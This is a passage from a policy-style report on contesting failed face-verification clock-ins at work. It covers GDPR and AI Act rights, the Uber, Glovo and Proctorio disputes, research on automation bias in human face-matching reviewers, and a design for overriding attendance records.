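The warehouse worker should speak to the supervisor first, on the same day. The supervisor can override the failed match before payroll runs. She saw the worker at 09:00 and can ask colleagues where the worker had been until then. If that fails, the worker should write to the HR department and to the data protection officer, if there is one. The letter can combine several rights. It should request the data from 07:58 to 09:00 and ask the employer to correct the recorded absence, not to use it in the meantime, and to keep the camera footage.

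If HR receives the letter on 7 December, the employer must reply by 7 January, or by early March if it validly extends the deadline. If payroll closes on 31 December, the employer can meet the legal deadline and still underpay her that month. A courier in Slovakia who asked for a review on 7 December should have a written answer by 21 December.

Each side's burden of proof depends on which body hears the dispute. Under the GDPR, the employer is responsible for the accuracy of its records and must be able to demonstrate compliance, so it should be able to support a recorded absence with more than a failed match. The worker still needs to explain what is wrong and offer whatever evidence she has, such as the failed attempt under her badge number, a scanner login at 08:04 or a colleague who worked beside her.

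National law governs claims for unpaid wages, and the worker often has to show first that she worked. The EU Court's 2019 ruling on recording hours does not necessarily change that. Germany's Federal Labour Court, for example, held in 2022 that the ruling did not shift the burden of proof in claims for overtime pay. Some contracts and collective agreements also set short time limits for wage claims, so a worker who waits three months for a GDPR reply could lose her claim. Few people will go to court over €15, so the employer's own procedure matters more than any of these rights.

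### A fair challenge procedure

A fair procedure begins by notifying the worker as soon as a check fails. The terminal should display a message saying that her arrival was not recorded and whom to see about it, because a red light alone is ambiguous. Before payroll closes, she should also get a message listing any hours set to go unpaid. That would also alert workers whose hours were credited to a colleague.

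The employer should then give reasons without waiting for a request. These should explain the result, not just state it ("Absent 08:00 to 09:00"), so that the worker knows what evidence would help. For example, the employer could write, "The terminal did not recognise you at 07:58, and we found no other evidence that you were on site."

Both sides should be able to submit evidence and see what the other has submitted. The employer has the logs, the footage and the rota, while the worker may have only a colleague's word. If the employer deleted the picture or the footage after the worker complained, the reviewer should not count the missing evidence against her.

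The reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive expressly requires this, so a supervisor could end up reviewing her own decision. In the warehouse, someone in HR could be the reviewer, provided they can change the attendance record and do more than ask the supervisor what happened.

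The deadline for deciding a challenge should depend on when the harm would occur. Two working days would be reasonable for an ordinary clock-in, or less if payroll is about to close. The directive's two weeks would suit a complicated dispute, such as one over several months of credited hours.

If the reviewer cannot decide in time, the employer should pay the disputed hour and recover it later if the claim proves false and national law allows it. Even if all 220 false rejections in a month each put an hour's pay in dispute, the total would be €3,300. If dishonest claims made up a twentieth of that amount and the employer never recovered the money, it would lose about €165. Withholding pay in every doubtful case would leave honest workers unpaid because of the terminal's errors until someone reviewed their claims.

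A remedy has to cover everything that followed from the error. The employer should pay for any time the error left unpaid, correct the attendance record and withdraw any lateness flag or warning based on it. It should also look for the cause. A worker with a bad enrolment photograph may fail 11 checks a month, and a new photograph would help her more than winning 11 separate challenges.

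## What happened when people contested automated identity checks?

People have challenged automated checks in courts, tribunals and complaints to regulators. The four disputes below concerned British or Dutch equality law or the GDPR, not Article 14, which does not apply yet. Only two involved software that compares faces.

| Dispute | What the software did | Does it concern face verification? | How it ended |
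|---|---|---|---|
| Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats, UK | Compared selfies with a profile photograph and flagged unusual logins | Partly, because a failed photo check contributed to his removal | Settlement, March 2024 |
| Uber drivers, Amsterdam | Flagged possible fraud | No, it concerns the human review of the resulting decision | Drivers won access to data, April 2023 |
| Foodinho (Glovo), Italy | Checked riders' faces, scored riders and allocated orders | Partly, alongside other automated decisions | €5 million fine and a ban on the face checks, November 2024 |
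| Robin Pocornie and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | Looked for a face in the webcam picture | No, it only detected whether a face was there | No discrimination by the software found, October 2023 |

### Manjang's dark photograph

Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. In 2020, the app began asking couriers for selfies, which Uber compared with their profile photographs. Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) gives Uber's description of the process. Couriers could choose whether software or people checked the selfie. If the software found no match, three people reviewed it. If the courier had chosen human review, the check failed when at least two of three reviewers saw no match. After a first failure, Uber asked the courier to register any substitute using the account. A later failure led to deactivation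 unless the courier appealed successfully.

By Uber's count, Manjang went through 43 checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. He chose the software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human review for the other seven and failed one, on 1 December 2020. Four days later, Uber asked him to register a substitute, and he did not.

At 21:13 on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him that it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. At 23:56 he received a message that he had failed a face check. He denied sharing the account, wrote that the algorithm seemed racist, and asked for a person to look at his photographs. By 10:58 the next morning, an agent called Ken had told him that the decision stood. He could not use the app, or get work through it, for 139 days.

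In the litigation, Uber gave a different explanation, recorded in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023). A rule called Bounce flags logins when a change of device, the location and the time suggest that a second person is using the account. Another rule, McFly, deactivates the account after four such flags if the courier has also previously failed a photo check. Manjang had four flags from 28 and 29 April and the failed photo check from December.

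Uber argued that McFly was not fully automated, because people either had checked the photograph or would have if the courier had asked. This argument is weak because the reviewers in December decided only whether a selfie matched, not whether Manjang should lose his account five months later.

The human reviewers had probably also got the match wrong. When Uber reviewed the case, it could not confirm the failure because the December selfie was no longer available, for privacy reasons. It restored Manjang's account on 16 September 2021. Uber later recovered the photograph and concluded that it was dark but likely did show him. On Uber's own figures, the software had recognised him every time, and human reviewers made the one apparent false rejection. But if each check were independent, 36 passes in a row would still be compatible with the software rejecting him up to about 8% of the time.

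Nobody told Manjang that his account was working again. Uber blamed staff absences and confusion about which team should write to him, but it also claimed that he went online about half an hour after it restored his access.

### What Uber's support staff could see

Uber had an Incident Response Team that could review a deactivation. Manjang's complaint went from first-level to second-level support but never reached that team, which Uber put down to human error. Uber stressed that people had sent every email after the first, but neither support team had access to the photo-check records, so they had no basis for a second opinion. Uber could not establish what review, if any, had taken place before Ken replied.

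Uber's main evidence was a log called "safety lens". For each check, it showed the date, the result, and whether software or people had made the comparison. Uber considered the log decisive because Manjang had claimed that software rejected his face, and the log showed no such rejection. Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim, or at least to make him pay a £1,000 deposit to continue.

As evidence, Manjang had Uber's contradictory messages and his memory of constant requests for selfies. His lawyers argued that the log was incomplete, because the app made couriers retake some selfies without recording the first attempt. Uber's witness answered that these attempts did not count as failures and could not lead to deactivation. Both sides could be right, because a log may list every formal failure and still omit how often the app made a particular courier try again. Someone testing for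 bias would need that information.

In July 2022 the judge refused to end the case early, calling the log "only one piece of the puzzle". Uber had provided no documents about the unusual logins and no written procedures. When Uber appealed, the appeal tribunal paused the appeal so that the company could ask the original judge to reconsider. Uber did not explain Bounce and McFly until after that, in correspondence in 2023, two years after the deactivation.

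The judge confirmed most of the decision in October 2023 but struck out one claim Manjang had wanted to make, that Uber's incomplete answers during the lawsuit were themselves harassment and victimisation. The law protects what parties write for legal proceedings. The judge also declined to admit an audio recording that Manjang's side had not disclosed in time. Uber claimed legal privilege over the circumstances in which it had restored his account, so they were never disclosed.

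Manjang and Uber Eats settled in March 2024, nearly three years after the deactivation and eight months before a planned 17-day hearing. The EHRC, the British equality regulator that helped fund the case, complained in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that Manjang had no effective way to challenge the decision. Uber told BBC News, in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, that its checks include "robust human review". The law firm BCLP (2024) notes that the settlement leaves the question of racial bias in the software untested.

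### The Amsterdam rulings on human review

The Dutch cases against Uber deal much more directly with what counts as human review, although they began with suspected fraud rather than a failed face check. Uber's risk team used software to detect potentially fraudulent behaviour. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber deactivated a driver only after two team members agreed. Four drivers who had lost their accounts, and with them much of their income, asked Uber for the personal data behind the decisions. The first court accepted that people had made those decisions.

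The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each fraud signal by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). Uber had deactivated the drivers without hearing them first. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based their decision on that conversation.

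WageIndicator's summary confusingly ends with the first court's finding that every case involved meaningful human intervention. Fountain Court and Eurofound (2023) both report that the appeal court rejected this finding.

Uber required two employees to agree before deactivating a driver's account, so on paper they had the authority to save it. Although this seems a stronger safeguard than one supervisor at a factory gate, Uber could not show that the employees had ever used that authority, and the court was unwilling to infer a real review from their formal roles alone. The warehouse could face the same difficulty if its supervisor kept no record of what she had checked.

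The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data on which it had based the deactivations, so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. The drivers did not win back their accounts. Uber could not withhold everything by citing trade secrets. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the companies in the three linked cases, two against Uber and one against its competitor Ola, had two months to comply or risk daily penalties.

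Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for not properly explaining its decisions to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day it still did not comply.

The same court found Uber's explanation to another driver sufficient. Uber had told him that a rule compared the number of rides he completed in a given period with the number of cancelled rides for which he received a fee, and that too many paid cancellations in a short time had triggered the flag. This standard is low, and a company could meet it for a failed clock-in with a few sentences. Uber still insisted that people had made the decisions, and told TaxiPoint that the rulings concerned only a few drivers it had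 deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

### The Dutch fine of 2026

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions.

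Uber disputes this. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also told the Associated Press that the policies in question ended years ago (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, a note by the law firm Hunton.

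The decision does not concern face checks either, but the authority treated even a temporary suspension as a significant effect, because a driver whose account is blocked cannot earn. If that finding is upheld on appeal, it will also count against apps that automatically lock couriers out after a failed selfie. The fine adds little on permanent deactivation for fraud, the subject of the 2023 ruling, since CNIL lists only temporary suspensions under that heading.

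### Foodinho and the message to a dead rider

Foodinho runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy. In October 2022 one of its riders, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The platform then sent him a standard message that it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms. Press reports of the message led the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation on its own initiative.

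Two years later, in November 2024, the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders and prohibited it from continuing to use face recognition to verify their identity. It held that the company had no valid legal basis for processing riders' biometric data. This finding did not depend on whether the software had wrongly rejected anyone, so even a face check that made no mistakes would have been unlawful.

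The decision also covered Foodinho's software for scoring riders and assigning them orders. The scores affected who could book the best shifts. The Garante found that riders had no proper way to give their side, contest the result or get a person to intervene. It also told the company to rewrite the standard messages it sent when it blocked or deactivated an account.

It is harder to establish what an individual rider lost here than in the other disputes, because no rider brought the case and nobody had to prove that a particular shift was lost. This also made the case easier to win. The Garante could inspect the company and demand its documents, whereas Manjang had to get the rules from Uber by writing one letter after another. But a regulator's fine goes to the state, so a rider who had missed a week's work because of a failed selfie check would still have had to claim the lost pay separately.

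### Pocornie and the exam software

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had to take exams at home during the Covid-19 pandemic with the monitoring software Proctorio. She reported that it repeatedly failed to detect her face or flagged the room as too dark, and that she had to shine a lamp into her face to take part. She also worried during exams that the software might interrupt her.

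Proctorio's face detection checks only whether there is a face in the picture. It did not compare Pocornie with an enrolment photograph, so a failure to detect a face was not a false rejection, though it can affect the student in much the same way.

In July 2022 she complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on discrimination. In an interim ruling that December, the Institute found enough evidence to presume that the software had discriminated against her. Research showing that face detection works less well on darker skin supported her account. Dutch equality law then required the university to prove otherwise.

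The university denied that the software had put her at a disadvantage and produced an analysis of the exam logs. In October 2023 the Institute accepted this evidence, which did not show that she had needed longer than other students to get into her exams. It therefore found no discrimination in the use of Proctorio, but criticised the university for handling her complaint carelessly.

Pocornie's experience was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, but the records did not support her explanation for it. The university had to spend months proving something it could have checked when she first complained. The ruling covers only one student's exams, so it doesn't show that the software worked equally well for everyone.

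### Evidence, authority and the burden of proof

Access to evidence was the main influence on these disputes. Manjang's case survived because Uber's records were incomplete and its explanations kept changing, while Pocornie's main claim failed because the university's records were good enough to defeat it. In both cases the organisation held almost all the relevant evidence, and a complainant could not know beforehand whether the logs would support the complaint.

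Missing evidence hurt the side that had the burden of proof. In the Amsterdam drivers' case, Uber had to show that its staff in Kraków had really reviewed the software's flags, and it could not. Manjang, however, would have had to prove at trial that the checks put Black couriers at a particular disadvantage, and he could not do that with his own 43 checks. In February 2022 his lawyers had asked Uber for the pass rates of its computer and human checks. But a company that never counts its failures by group could answer such a request truthfully without giving the courier the evidence he needed.

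The reviewer's authority mattered most before anyone went to court. A person who could see the December selfie and restore the account might have settled Manjang's complaint on 1 May 2021. Ken, who handled the complaint, could do neither as far as the records show, and the matter took another 35 months. In the Amsterdam case, the reviewers had the authority, so the dispute was about whether they had used it.

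Four disputes are too few to show how challenges usually end, especially as two concern Uber and all four attracted a union, a regulator or a campaign group. Disputes over a single lost shift rarely attract such help, and Manjang said he could not have taken on Uber without it.

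## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In Manjang's case, Uber's human reviewers probably got the face match wrong, not its software. Psychologists have found that people often make this kind of mistake, even those who compare faces for a living. Seeing a computer's answer also shifts people's judgements towards it. The warehouse supervisor reviews only people the terminal has refused, so she always knows the computer's answer before she looks.

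### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 passport officers at their desks in Sydney. Students presented a card, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph on a laptop showed that student or a lookalike. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was easier than real work, because the photographs were only days old and the experimenter had picked each lookalike from only 17 people.

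Two years later the researchers asked the same students for new pictures, and had 27 officers and 38 untrained students compare them with older ones. Together the two groups correctly judged only 70.9% of the pairs that showed the same person, and 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took longer over each pair but were no more accurate overall. Some had more than 20 years' experience, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely learn whether they were right. A supervisor who never learns the outcome of her decisions may fail to improve for the same reason.

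The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs in the live test, while officers and students together failed to match 29% of the same-person pairs in the later test. The age of the photographs probably explains much of the gap. The tests also differed in other ways, but earlier research had found that a live person was no easier to match than a photograph. Renewing enrolment photographs is an inexpensive way for an employer to address this problem.

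A terminal that searches all 500 templates may show the supervisor several candidates instead of one, which makes the check even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to pick the eight closest faces to each applicant from more than a million passport photographs. Participants had to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. Passport officers who used such software every day were right 48.1% of the time, untrained people 47.6%, and seven specialist facial examiners 69.1%. The task was difficult because the software was good at finding lookalikes. A supervisor should do better than 48%, because a search of 500 workers would find fewer close lookalikes and many of the passport photographs were taken years apart. She would do better still if the worker tapped a badge, which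 reduces the list to one face.

### When the computer answers first

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested 376 volunteers on 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the labels came from a computer or from another person. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so any difference between the two halves' answers came from the label.

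When a pair showed the same person, volunteers recognised this 70% of the time without a label, 72% with the label "same" and 66% with the label "different". When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers were wrong 25% of the time with the label "same" and 17% with "different". They could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but the labels changed how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match, much as an employer changes this by moving a terminal's threshold. The labels had the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person.

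Six percentage points is a modest effect, but more recent experiments have found larger ones. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed people the output of a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. In the first of three experiments, with 94 participants, people's accuracy was about 19% lower when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right, and it was also lower than when people had no advice. Deference may not explain all of the 19% gap, because the algorithm tended to fail on pairs whose similarity was close to its threshold, and people may find those pairs hard too.

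*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) avoided this problem by asking 129 people to judge each pair of faces twice, before and after seeing the system's answer. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31% of its starting level between the two judgments if people had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% if they had seen them for two or five. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant. In the 774 judgments on which the system was wrong, people abandoned a correct answer 138 times (about 18%). They did so a third of the time when they had been guessing, but only 7% of the time when they had felt sure.

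The system's verdict helped more often than it hurt and raised people's overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. People missed many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. Kokje and colleagues also found that people with the algorithm's help did not, on average, do better than the algorithm alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), the system made no errors, and no participant matched its score. When the job is only to compare two photographs, adding an average person to a good algorithm tends to make the results worse.

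These experiments probably underestimate real supervisors in some ways and overestimate them in others. The participants were mostly untrained volunteers with little at stake, and in Hua's study the faces disappeared before the verdict appeared, so participants could not look again as a supervisor can. However, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people rely more on the algorithm when masks cover the faces. Workers in dust masks are among those the terminal is most likely to refuse, so supervisors may be most inclined to follow the terminal when it is least reliable.

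### The warehouse's failed checks

In this hypothetical example, the terminal refuses 10 genuine workers and 5 impostors (colleagues using someone else's badge) a day. Over 22 working days, that makes 220 genuine workers and 110 impostors. The accuracy rates below are also hypothetical.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Genuine workers still refused in a month | Impostors who get through | Share of refused people who are genuine |
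|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on both groups | 33 | 16 or 17 | 26% |
| 60% on genuine workers, 85% on impostors | 88 | 16 or 17 | 48% |

The 60% figure represents a reviewer who defers to the terminal. If the label in Howard's experiment is a good guide, deference would lower accuracy by about 4 points, from 85% to 81%, and leave 42 workers refused. The 18-point drop in Hua would lower it to 67% and leave 73 refused. If accuracy instead fell by 31% of its starting level, as it did in Hua's ten-second condition, it would drop to 59% and leave 91 refused. So 60% is pessimistic but possible. Old enrolment photographs could have a similar effect even without deference, because a reviewer who recognised only 70.9% of genuine pairs would leave 64 workers refused.

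A reviewer who defers to the system should also reject more impostors, so fewer than 16 would probably get through in the second case. An employer that counts only the frauds it catches would therefore see this reviewer as an improvement.

The supervisor also has less reason to trust the terminal than the participants had to trust their algorithms. Hua and colleagues told people, truthfully, that the system would be right on 92.3% of trials. The warehouse terminal may be right in about 99% of its 1,000 daily checks, but ten of the 15 people it refuses are genuine. A vendor's accuracy figure on the review screen would therefore mislead her. Knowing that two out of three people the terminal refused last month were genuine would help her more, because she could then start by presuming that the next person it refuses is genuine too.

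### A supervisor who knows the worker

The experiments described so far used unfamiliar faces. White and colleagues (2014) note that people are extremely accurate at matching faces they know, in contrast to the officers' poor results. Howard's volunteers also judged two pairs of well-known public figures, and 343 of the 376 got both right, whereas the volunteers were right only about three-quarters of the time with strangers. The celebrity pairs were meant to be easy, so this comparison isn't a fair measure of the gap, but it also suggests that people are better at matching familiar faces.

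A supervisor who has worked with someone for a year can recognise them at a glance after a failed match, even if the light was poor or the enrolment photograph is old. A remote reviewer comparing two photographs, like those who failed Manjang's selfie, is doing the task on which passport officers made so many errors. An employer that moves its reviews from the gate to a distant service centre may save money, but it loses the reviewer's familiarity with the worker, which is the only advantage that makes a human reviewer clearly better than the software.

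With 500 workers, some of them new or from an agency, the supervisor won't know everyone. She can still check the badge and the rota, ask the worker who her team leader is, or take another picture in better light. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, a colleague using a borrowed badge probably knows the team leader's name too. But the checks fail for different reasons from the face comparison, so a worker who passes several of them is very likely genuine. For pay, the supervisor doesn't have to decide at the gate, because by ten o'clock colleagues can say whether the worker was there that morning.

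Extra information can also mislead reviewers. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants looked for an unknown offender among three candidates. They thought the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes looked more like the offender, although the researchers had assigned that history at random. A note on the review screen that a worker was "flagged for suspected fraud in March" could have the same effect. The screen should show the rota and the worker's start date, because they help the supervisor judge whether she should be at work. It can leave out past suspicions until the supervisor has compared the faces.

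### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, concluded from such findings that people mostly cannot do the oversight these rules require. Green argued that the rules therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would have a say in whether to approve it.

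The warehouse could easily fit this description. Suppose the employer buys a cheap terminal that performs like the median product at a border kiosk, with 132 false rejections a day, and cites the supervisor as the safeguard. When workers lose pay, the vendor can say that its instructions required a review, and the employer can say that the supervisor confirmed each absence. The supervisor then takes the blame for the terminal's errors, despite having the least control over it.

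In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's rule on automation bias focuses on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. At the warehouse, the employer controls much of that context, including how long the queue gets and whether the supervisor has other work. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that a requirement of awareness alone is hard to enforce, and they question whether the law should go further and regulate the risk of bias itself.

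Experiments support the doubt that awareness of automation bias prevents it. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, which Howard and colleagues set out to replicate, people followed labels on pairs of faces even when told to ignore the labels. A training slide that warns supervisors about automation bias may therefore satisfy the Act's wording but change very little about how they check identities at the gate.

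Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and deployers to be accountable. The draft European standard on human oversight already has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could do the former if it requires results from real users. The psychologists are more hopeful than Green. White and colleagues (2015) found that examiners performed much better than ordinary officers, and argue that selection, training and mentorship can make the whole system more accurate.

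Green's critique is strongest where a reviewer has only two photographs and the machine's result to go on. It is weaker at the warehouse gate, where the supervisor has evidence of her own. If the terminal is already in place, even the reviewer with 60% accuracy clears 132 genuine workers a month who would otherwise have gone unpaid. The comparison is different if the employer has not yet bought the terminal and would not risk installing it without a supervisor to cite as a safeguard. In that case, the 88 workers who remain unpaid are a result of the oversight rule as well as of the terminal. Green's demand for evidence beforehand addresses this problem, and an employer could meet it with a trial of a few weeks in which nobody's pay depends on the terminal.

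### Hiding the verdict

The obvious way to stop reviewers deferring to the computer is to have them decide before they see its answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 86 people in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one condition, participants saw the algorithm's answer alongside the faces. In another, they decided first and saw the algorithm's answer only if it differed from theirs.

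Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between deciding before seeing the algorithm's verdict and seeing it from the start. When people decided first, they deferred less to the algorithm, and they kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the verdict wrongly contradicted it. But in about a quarter of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, they had independently made the same mistake, as can happen when a photograph is dark, so nothing prompted them to look again. Because of these cases, they caught fewer of the algorithm's errors than when they saw its verdict from the start.

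In two further experiments, participants could choose when to see the verdict or a similarity score. Neither option improved accuracy. Participants asked for the verdict on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably the ones they were unsure about, and then tended to follow it.

With a time clock, hiding the verdict achieves nothing if the supervisor reviews only failed checks, because she knows that every case she sees has failed. The employer would have to mix in some checks that the terminal accepted. Adding 15 accepted checks to the day's 15 failures would take an extra two and a half minutes at ten seconds each, and might also reveal a false acceptance or two. This works for a reviewer who goes through photographs before payroll closes, but not at the gate, where the worker is standing in front of a red light that shows the check failed.

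In the other 2026 study, Kokje and colleagues found that showing people the similarity score made them slightly more accurate when the algorithm was right but no better at catching its mistakes. The 2024 study with the error-free system found one benefit: people leaned less towards "match" when they saw the score without a verdict.

### Choosing and combining reviewers

People differ far more in their ability to match faces than training or experience can explain. Some of the Sydney officers scored 100% and others less than 70%. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared students and professional examiners with seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability. The table also includes the passport officers from the 2015 study.

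| Group | Difficult pairs of photographs | Lists of eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 82% | 46% |
| Passport officers | Not tested | 48% |
| Facial examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |

The groups at the top are small, and the differences between examiners and super-recognisers are not statistically significant. But their lead in accuracy over everyone else is much larger than the improvement from any change to the screen. If the warehouse replaced a reviewer who is right 85% of the time with one who is right 95% of the time, the number of workers still refused would fall from 33 a month to 11. A warehouse is unlikely to choose its shift supervisors by a face test, and hardly needs to if they know their staff. Those reasons don't apply to a delivery platform with a pool of remote reviewers, and a standard test of 40 pairs takes only a few minutes.

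Training has a weaker record. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a course in comparing faces feature by feature, but they did no better than the public. White and colleagues (2014) report modest gains from telling trainees after each pair of faces whether they were right.

Combining a human's judgment with an algorithm's can work well. A 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, summarised by Kokje and colleagues, statistically combined one facial examiner's judgment with an algorithm's and reached perfect accuracy on its test. The examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces separately, so neither could influence the other. But Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues stress in *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* that combining two judgments can help or harm, depending on who is paired with whom. If a combined score could overrule the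 supervisor, she would also lose the power to override the system, which Article 14 requires her to have. The employer could use the combined score only to decide which cases to review again.

Using two human reviewers avoids that complication. Suppose the warehouse refuses someone only when both reviewers, working separately, say the faces don't match. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, 5 genuine workers a month would be refused, compared with 33 for a single reviewer. But 30 or 31 impostors would get through, almost twice as many as with one reviewer. In practice, a bad photograph will often mislead both reviewers, so the real gain would be smaller. An employer that cares more about unpaid workers than about the occasional false clock-in may still find a second review worth the extra time.

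### Workload and planted errors

Fysh and Bindemann cite several studies in which, over a single long session, people became considerably worse at noticing that two faces belonged to different people. *Face matching in a long task* found that neither enforced rest nor switching desks kept accuracy up. Breaks do not seem to prevent the decline, so an employer with many failed checks needs more reviewers or a better terminal.

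Most of the warehouse's 15 daily reviews arrive within half an hour, with a queue behind each one, so the supervisor is rushed, although 15 reviews are too few to tire anyone. In Hua's experiment, people who saw the faces for two seconds were less accurate than those who had ten, and changed their answers more often after seeing the verdict. The employer can remove most of this pressure by letting refused workers start their shift and having the supervisor review the cases later that morning. An impostor might then work a few hours on a colleague's badge, but that is a small risk compared with a rushed decision about someone's pay.

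Another cause of deference is that people stop checking a system that is right time after time. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first completed a round where the algorithm was always right and they got feedback on their answers. Afterwards they relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong. Planting occasional errors might keep reviewers alert, and it would also show the employer how many mistakes they miss.

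AESIA would use its "forced error" mode for training and testing, but never in live operation. White and colleagues (2015) suggest inserting known matches into reviewers' ordinary work, because tests outside it may overestimate how well they perform. The two positions can be reconciled, because a planted pair of photographs from two volunteers, with no attendance record attached, cannot cost anyone pay, whatever the reviewer decides.

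There is little evidence that planted errors make reviewers better, though they can measure how good reviewers are. One planted pair a day gives 22 a month, and a reviewer who is right 85% of the time could easily score anywhere between 70% and 100% on those. It takes about 200 pairs to narrow that range to 5 points either way, so a warehouse with several supervisors should pool their results before drawing conclusions about its review process, and should not discipline any one of them over a bad month.

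## How should override, stopping and manual fallback be built?

A reviewer who recognises a worker the identity check has refused achieves little if the payroll program still deducts the hour. The software has to keep a doubtful clock-in open, send the reviewer's decision to every system that uses it, and give workers another way to record their hours when the terminal stops. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and stop a high-risk system, but the text published by the European Commission does not prescribe a design. The design proposed here for the warehouse is consistent with the article, but other designs could also comply.

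### Five states for a clock-in

Each arrival or departure creates an entry in the attendance record, which is always in one of five states.

| State | Meaning | Do the hours count for pay? | Who can move an entry into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The terminal or a person has confirmed who came and when | Yes | The terminal after a match, or the supervisor |
| Inconclusive | The terminal found no match, for whatever reason | Provisionally | The terminal |
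| Under review | Someone disputes the entry, or nobody has settled it by the end of the shift | Provisionally | The worker, the supervisor, HR, or the software after a time limit |
| Rejected | Two people have found that the claimed time does not count | No | The supervisor together with a second approver |
| Corrected | A correction entry has replaced the recorded time | Yes, at the new time | The supervisor, with a second approver if pay falls |

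The terminal cannot mark an entry as rejected. When it refuses a face, as it did at 07:58, the entry becomes inconclusive, and the badge tap time counts until someone decides otherwise. A dark picture and a clear picture of a stranger both produce an inconclusive entry, so the software should attach the reason to let the supervisor look at the clear mismatches first.

An expired time limit must never lead to a rejection. If nobody has dealt with an inconclusive entry by the end of the shift, the software puts it under review. If the review is still open when payroll closes, the worker gets paid. If the software rejected unreviewed entries by default, a worker whose supervisor was too busy to look would face the same deduction as if there were no supervisor.

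Any entry, even an accepted one, can go back under review, because the terminal may have credited the hours to the wrong person or its clock may have been fast. If a worker challenges a rejection, someone who took no part in it should decide the challenge. People may put their own entries under review but may not otherwise change them, and nobody can delete an entry.

### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

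Article 14 distinguishes between disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and each needs different software. Disregarding an output means taking no action on it, which works only if the output has no effect until someone acts. A supervisor can disregard a lateness flag that only appears on her screen, but not one that has already triggered a pay deduction.

Overriding means replacing an output before it takes effect. If the system refuses a worker at 07:58 and the supervisor sees her at her workstation at 08:05, the supervisor accepts the 07:58 entry, and no other system receives an absence. Reversing means undoing an output that has already taken effect, so the software has to find everything the output changed.

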